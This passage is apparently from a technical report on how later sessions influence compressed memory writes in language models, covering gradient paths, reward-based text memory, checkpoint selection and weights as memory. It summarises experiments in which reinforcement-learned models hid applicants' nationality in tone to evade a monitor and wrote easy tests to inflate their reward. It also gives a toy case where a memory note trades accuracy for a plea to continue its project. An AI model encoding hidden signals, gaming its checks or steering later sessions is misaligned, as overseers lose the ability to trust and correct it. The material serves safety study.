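MERLIN also lets later events into the memory without using gradients. It adds to each row a decaying average of the vectors written afterwards, so the row for a landmark can also describe the goal the agent reached next. In one task, the agent had to eat objects to find out which were worth points. The researchers could decode the reward for eating an object with 93% accuracy from the added part of the row written when the agent first approached it.

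All of this happens within one episode, because each episode starts with a blank memory. If a designer kept the memory between episodes and summed the rewards across them, the same loss would connect writes to later sessions.

### Attention reconstruction uses later queries as constants

The Compressive Transformer's attention-reconstruction loss is harder to classify because its queries come from later text than the activations the compressor stores. Rae and colleagues put a stop-gradient on the current window, so the loss sends no gradient to the network that produced the queries, but the queries still affect the compressor's gradient.

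Later text can reverse the gradient for a memory write. In the earlier example, two activations have different keys and the values 4 and 2. Suppose the slot that replaces them currently has the value 3. If the later query matches the first activation, the loss is |4 − 3|, and its derivative with respect to the slot's value is −1, so training raises the value. If the query matches the second activation, the derivative is +1, so training lowers the value.

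With attention reconstruction, if a session boundary fell between the old activations and the current window, the start of the new session would influence what the compressor learned to keep from the old one. The auto-encoding loss does not depend on the current window, because it uses only the old activations and the slots.

The stop-gradient limits this influence. The current window's queries depend partly on slots that the compressor wrote earlier. If the window had no stop-gradient and the graph extended back to those writes, the compressor could lower its loss by writing slots that lead to queries that are easier to serve. With the stop-gradient, it can only learn to serve the queries that occur.

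### Reach by method

The table applies these distinctions to the main methods. The second column lists later tokens whose prediction error sends a gradient to the memory write. The third lists later data that affect the gradient only as inputs.

| Method and training signal | Later tokens that send gradients | Later data used only as inputs | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressive Transformer, auto-encoding loss | None | None | None |
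| Compressive Transformer, attention-reconstruction loss | None | Activations of the current window, as queries | One window, or 768 characters on Enwik8 |
| Compressive Transformer, prediction loss through time | The next window | None | One window |
| In-context autoencoder, reconstruction | None | None | None |
| In-context autoencoder, continuation | The text after the passage | None | Up to 512 tokens |
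| In-context autoencoder, instruction tuning | The response | The prompt | Up to 512 tokens, including the prompt |
| Gist tokens | The answer | The input to the task | The end of the training example |
| AutoCompressors | The next segment | None | Usually 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, with a cut-off after two compression steps |

The in-context autoencoder is trained on reconstruction and continuation losses in the same stage, so its compressor receives gradients from later text throughout that stage. Dropping the continuation loss would remove those gradients and make the training purely reconstructive.

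In the gist-token method of Mu and colleagues, the task input adds no loss, but it affects the gradient that flows from the loss on the answer back to the gist token.

An AutoCompressor's gradients extend back over far fewer segments than its memory does. In a 20-segment document, the model reads the first segment's vectors in all 19 later segments, but the losses near the end of the document have no gradient path back to the writing of those vectors.

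In all of these methods, gradients stay within a single training example. The distances in the table are therefore within one document or request, and they apply to later sessions only if the training examples span several sessions.

### Shared weights are a separate influence

Even with a stop-gradient on every memory, a later session can change how the compressor writes, because all sessions use the same parameters. In the example, R₂ contributes a gradient of −12 to w through the second write. With a step size of 0.01, this raises w from 0.5 to 0.62. The next time the compressor receives a context of 2, it writes 1.24 instead of 1.

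This differs from crediting the earlier write. The −12 measures how R₂ changes when the compressor writes m₂ differently with m₁ held constant, so it excludes any effect that changing m₁ would have had on R₂. Training raises w because the second memory was a poor record of the second context. Any change in how the compressor treats the first context is a side effect, which may make the first memory a better or worse record. The side effect does depend on the data, though, because a compressor that receives mostly invoices in later sessions will become better at storing invoices.

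Shared weights matter more when some of the losses depend on later text. Ge and colleagues first train their compressor partly on reconstruction and then update the same weights to answer prompts. After the second stage, every memory reflects the kinds of prompts in the training set, including memories of contexts that only ever had a reconstruction loss. Ruling out gradient influence from later text therefore requires checking every loss that updates the compressor, not just the loss attached to one write.

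Predicting later text can also have a weaker effect on memory writes, through the decoder. In the Compressive Transformer, the prediction loss trains the attention matrices, and the attention-reconstruction loss then uses those matrices as constants to train the compressor. Predicting later text therefore changes how the attention-reconstruction loss scores future writes.

### Testing a training set-up

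A developer can check for these influences by changing the later data and seeing whether the gradient for an earlier write changes. The compressor's weights need a separate copy for each session, with identical values, so that the gradient for the first write does not get mixed up with the gradients for later ones. The test then has four steps:

1. Fix the first context, all the weights and every source of randomness.
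2. Compute the complete training loss over all sessions and record the gradient for the first session's copy of the weights.
3. Replace the later contexts with different ones of the same length and repeat the calculation.
4. Compare the two gradients for the first copy.

In the numerical example, changing x₂ from 4 to 0 gives the following results for R₁ + R₂.

| Second context | First copy, with stop-gradient | First copy, without stop-gradient | Single shared w, with stop-gradient |
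|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | −7 | −16 |
| 0 | −4 | −3 | −4 |

The first copy's gradient stays at −4 only with the stop-gradient. The last column shows why separate copies are necessary. A developer who looked only at the shared parameter would see its gradient change from −16 to −4 and might wrongly conclude that a gradient from the second session reached the first write.

Some ordinary training steps can also produce a false positive in this comparison. Chevalier and colleagues divide their loss by the total number of tokens, so a longer later segment makes every other term smaller. Rae and colleagues clip the whole gradient whenever its norm exceeds 0.1, a step they describe as crucial. With clipping, a large error in a later session can shrink the update from an earlier write without changing its direction. The comparison should therefore use later contexts of equal length and gradients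 taken before clipping.

If swapping the later data does change the write's gradient, the developer can help locate the cause by computing the gradient of the later losses alone with respect to the stored memory m₁. A nonzero result means that a path leads from those losses back to the write. If the result is zero, the later data are probably entering as constants, as the queries do in attention reconstruction or the rewards do in MERLIN's target.

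An unchanged gradient is weaker evidence, because a path can be open but carry no gradient for a particular pair of contexts, for example when the later text doesn't use the memory. A convincing test needs many pairs, including some in which the later session clearly depends on a detail from the first. The test also covers only one training step, so it cannot detect influence that builds up through shared weights over many updates.

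## Influence from later sessions that needs no gradient path

Stop-gradients block only gradients, so a later session can still shape memory writes through a reward, text the model wrote, a developer's choice of checkpoint, or weight updates made while the model reads.

### Reconstruction as a reward

Many assistants keep their memory as text, such as a summary or a list of notes. Because choosing tokens is not differentiable, a reconstruction loss has no gradient path to the model that writes this text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the same obstacle in a system that turns a model's internal activations into English. The parameters of the network that writes the descriptions affect the loss only by changing how likely each description is. The system therefore uses reconstruction error as a reward signal, and training makes descriptions with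 low error more probable.

For memory, let r_i be the reward for session i, and let π_w(m_i | x_i, m_(i−1)) be the probability that a compressor with parameters w writes the text m_i. The policy gradient is

∇J = E[ Σ_i G_i · ∇_w log π_w(m_i | x_i, m_(i−1)) ]

G_i = r_i + γ · r_(i+1) + γ² · r_(i+2) + …

E is the average over sampled memories, G_i is the return credited to write i, and γ is the discount factor. The rewards are plain numbers that multiply the gradient, so a stop-gradient has no effect on them. The write stays local only if its return excludes later rewards, which requires γ = 0.

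Suppose a compressor samples two notes at the end of a session. One is accurate and gets a reconstruction reward of 0.9. The other drops some facts to make room for a plea to continue the current project, and gets 0.7. The next session's reward is 0.2 after the accurate note and 0.8 after the note with the plea. Training usually compares each sample's reward with the group average. On reconstruction alone, the accurate note is 0.1 above average, so training favours it. With the later reward added at full weight, the totals are 1.1 and 1.5. The accurate note is then 0.2 below average, so training favours the note with the plea.

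If the later reward is also a reconstruction score, training rewards the compressor for making the next session easier to summarize, as it does when gradients pass through the context.

### A summarizer trained on masked histories

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, use a reward that stays local. Their summarizer, a language model with 2 billion parameters, compresses the history of an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools. One round of training goes as follows:

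1. The summarizer writes eight candidate summaries of the older part of a recorded history.
2. The software divides that older part into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random.
3. A frozen 9-billion-parameter model tries to restore the hidden blocks from the summary, the visible blocks and the recent turns.
4. Another language model scores each restored block for recall (how much of the original it contains) and precision (how much of it the original supports).
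5. The reward for a summary is the average of recall plus precision, minus λ times the summary's length as a share of the maximum.

Training then compares each summary's reward with the average of all eight. The recent turns come after the text being compressed, so a summary gains little by repeating what is already clear from them. But those turns already exist when the summarizer writes, and nothing that happens afterward affects the reward.

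This reward produced useful memories. On DeepSearchQA, a set of web research questions, an agent scored 0.29 with the summarizer before training, 0.48 with it after training, and 0.52 with its full history. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reconstruction reward with another model's direct rating of each summary, the agent scored 0.41.

In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model that overwrites a 1,024-token text memory after each chunk of a document. They reward only the final answer and give every earlier write equal credit for its result.

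Rewards from later answers can also train memory writes made in earlier conversations. *Mem-α* (2025) scores the memory left after a sequence of conversations by how well a separate process answers questions from it. *MemBuilder* (2026) reports that earlier systems gave a single reward at the end of dialogues spanning dozens of sessions. It asks questions after every session instead, because the model learns too little about individual writes from one late reward. This influence is therefore established for text memory. But these rewards depend on correct answers about conversations that have already taken place, so they favour useful notes and give the model no reason to steer conversations.

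A reward for predicting later targets can make a summary less faithful. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) argue in *MaxIM* that a summarizer could earn such a reward by inventing plausible text that fits the target. They add a second reward that ties each summary to the history it came from.

### What happens when later reward is cut off

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested in *MONA* how this kind of locality affects multi-step strategies. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains each step only on its own reward, as with γ = 0. That reward can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the future, but the judgement must not depend on what actually happens next.

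One of their experiments closely resembles a memory write. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to accept or reject the loan. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

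With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, yet the decisions were more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality. With MONA, the reward for the decision no longer reached the rewriting step. The model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

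The hidden signal came back when Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model make the decision and used the outcome as the approval score for the rewritten text. A frozen reader that continues the task brings later outcomes back into the reward, even if γ is 0. The frozen reader in SumOne avoids this problem because its task is to recover past text.

Cutting off later reward removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. A model could still pursue a long-term strategy it acquired in some other way, and a single bad write could still earn a high score. The benefit for compressed memory is an inference from the loan experiment, which had two steps and no reconstruction reward.

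### Text that the model wrote itself

A reconstruction score depends on the text as well as on the memory. Suppose an assistant can end a session with either a standard closing paragraph or a list of measurements, each 100 tokens long. If the decoder's loss is 0.01 per token for the paragraph and 0.5 for the list, the total losses are 1 and 50. This difference does no harm if the score trains only the compressor, which has no control over the text. If the score also trains the assistant that wrote the text, the assistant becomes more likely to write the paragraph, even when the user needs the measurements.

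Developers could create this incentive by accident. In *MemHarness* (2026), a model adapts retrieved memories to its current situation and then acts on them. Training gives the same score to every token the model produced in an attempt, including its reasoning, memory text and actions. The score reflects task success and correct formatting, so MemHarness does not reward text for being easy to reconstruct. But adding a reconstruction score to this kind of reward would also train the model's actions to raise that score.

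The closest experimental evidence is another test by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the test cases covered only whether they were valid and correct, not how thoroughly they tested the code. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote simple tests that were easy to pass. It got a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model got a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The experiment shows that a model can learn to make its own later test easier. It is still an inference that an assistant would do the same with text that its memory has to restore.

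If the targets are fixed, no change to the compressor can make them easier to reconstruct. The developer records the sessions first, then trains the compressor on the recordings without updating the model that wrote them. Zhang and colleagues do this with recorded search and programming histories. Their summarizer's earlier summaries may appear among its inputs, but they are never part of the text to be restored.

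This protection covers only one round of training. If an assistant then works from the new summaries and its sessions become training data, the next reconstruction targets depend partly on those summaries. Training still doesn't reward the assistant for writing text that is easy to reconstruct, unless developers also train it on these sessions and discard the ones that are hard to reconstruct.

Subtracting a baseline is a weaker safeguard. Jeong and colleagues point out that an easy target gets a good score even from an uninformative summary, so they subtract the score the target would get without any summary. In reconstruction, this would remove the advantage of the standard paragraph, which the decoder can guess anyway. But an assistant that received the adjusted score would gain from writing text that is hard to guess and easy to store, such as a random code.

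### Choosing checkpoints and settings by later performance

Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the best one. They may compare checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at different points in training, or different compression ratios and loss weights. If they judge these versions by performance in later sessions, that performance influences the memory even when every training loss is local.

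Researchers have used later performance to choose settings for compressed memory. On WikiText-103, Rae and colleagues first gave each layer 512 ordinary and 512 compressed memory slots. They tried other sizes on validation text and chose 500 ordinary and 1,500 compressed slots, which lowered test perplexity from 17.6 to 17.1. Zhang and colleagues compared length penalties by how well the summaries worked afterwards. Raising the penalty λ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the score on DeepSearchQA from 0.48 to 0.45, and on LongMemEval-S, a test of memory for long chats, from 0.47 to 0.38. Their final model uses 0.1, which affects how much every summary contains.

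It is less clear whether such choices could favour memories that steer later sessions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied a similar question in a very simple game. At each step an agent either defects or cooperates, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
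|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents with a policy gradient and γ = 0, so they were supposed to ignore the next step and defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here because it means giving up reward now to influence the future. These agents almost never learned to cooperate.

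The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, using populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. It trains the agents in parallel and, every few steps, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly changes the learning rates. The rewards and γ stayed the same, but in large populations with frequent copying, agents often learned to cooperate. Copying favours agents that are doing well now, and an agent that cooperates consistently is doing well partly because it cooperated earlier.

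Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without an outer loop. They used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, again with γ = 0, and the agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that repeats its choices usually cooperates just after it has already cooperated. The earlier cooperation raises the reward it then receives, so it overestimates the reward for cooperating. This happened only from specially chosen starting conditions, but it shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour with every algorithm.

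They also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions changed users' interests and how often users came back. With 20 recommenders and copying every 10 steps, accuracy rose faster than without the outer loop, and users' interests changed faster and further.

As a remedy, they proposed context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next agent in that copy. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the original level in most versions of the game, although cooperation still reached 20% with 10 agents and copying after every step. It also prevented the failure in Q-learning. It did not reduce the changes in the recommender's users, and the researchers consider it unsuitable for that setting because the separate groups of users become too different.

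Memory compression differs from these experiments in that researchers often evaluate a compressor on fixed text, which the memory cannot change. Steering could improve the results only in a live evaluation, such as an agent benchmark, where the memory affects what the agent does next.

Selection among compressors is also usually much weaker than in population-based training, which repeatedly selects and copies parameters. Choosing one of eight checkpoints conveys at most three bits of information about later performance. Selection is known to affect the contents of compressed memory, but the claim that it could produce steering is only an inference. Developers could avoid the risk by choosing checkpoints on reconstruction alone, though they would sometimes pick a memory that is easy to restore but hard to use.

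### Weights as a second memory

Rae and colleagues noticed another route when they sharply reduced the learning rate during training or set it to zero, and the performance of both the Compressive Transformer and their TransformerXL fell drastically. This is surprising at first, because a learning rate of zero leaves the parameters unchanged.

They attribute the drop to training on long articles in order, with parameter updates along the way. By the tenth window of an article, a model had already been trained on the first nine, which helped it predict the tenth. This help disappeared when the updates stopped.

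The weights were therefore acting as a second memory. Suppose an unusual surname appears in the first window. The prediction loss on that window changes the weights to make the surname more likely. The model may then predict it in the second window even if the compressor has dropped it from the memory slots. *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024) calls this "memory in weights", because the updates turn the parameters into a state that changes over time.

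The effect can be large. When Rae and colleagues continued to train their finished model on the WikiText-103 test articles, perplexity fell from 17.1 to 16.1. This drop of 1.0 equals the Compressive Transformer's advantage over their TransformerXL on the same benchmark. More recent models may benefit less. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) found that the gain depends on the type of attention. Models that combine attention with the recurrent design Gated DeltaNet gained only 0.3% to 0.8% at the best learning rate, and did worse at higher rates.

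Rae and colleagues describe the model's reliance on updates as a form of meta-learning. A simpler explanation is that the weights always fitted the most recent text and lost this advantage once they stopped changing. Their observation is consistent with both explanations, and in both, information passes from one window to the next through the weights.

To address this, they updated the parameters only once every four steps after the first 60,000 steps. They also considered updating only between articles, but rejected the idea because it would slow training too much. Updating less often makes the model less dependent on this second memory but doesn't remove the memory. Other researchers create such a memory deliberately. The model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) keeps training on the text it reads to compress that text into its weights, and its earlier training prepares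 the starting weights for this.

The same thing could happen between sessions if a system updated its weights after each one. Even if the compressor were trained only on reconstruction, the weights could carry information forward under a prediction or task loss. Later sessions would also change what the weights retained from earlier ones, whereas a stored memory slot stays as it was written. Rae and colleagues' results show this kind of carry-over between windows of the same article in a model with compressed memory, but carry-over between sessions is an inference. A developer can prevent it in a deployed model by keeping the weights fixed or resetting them before each session. During training, mixing sessions from unrelated users makes an update from one session less likely to help with the next.
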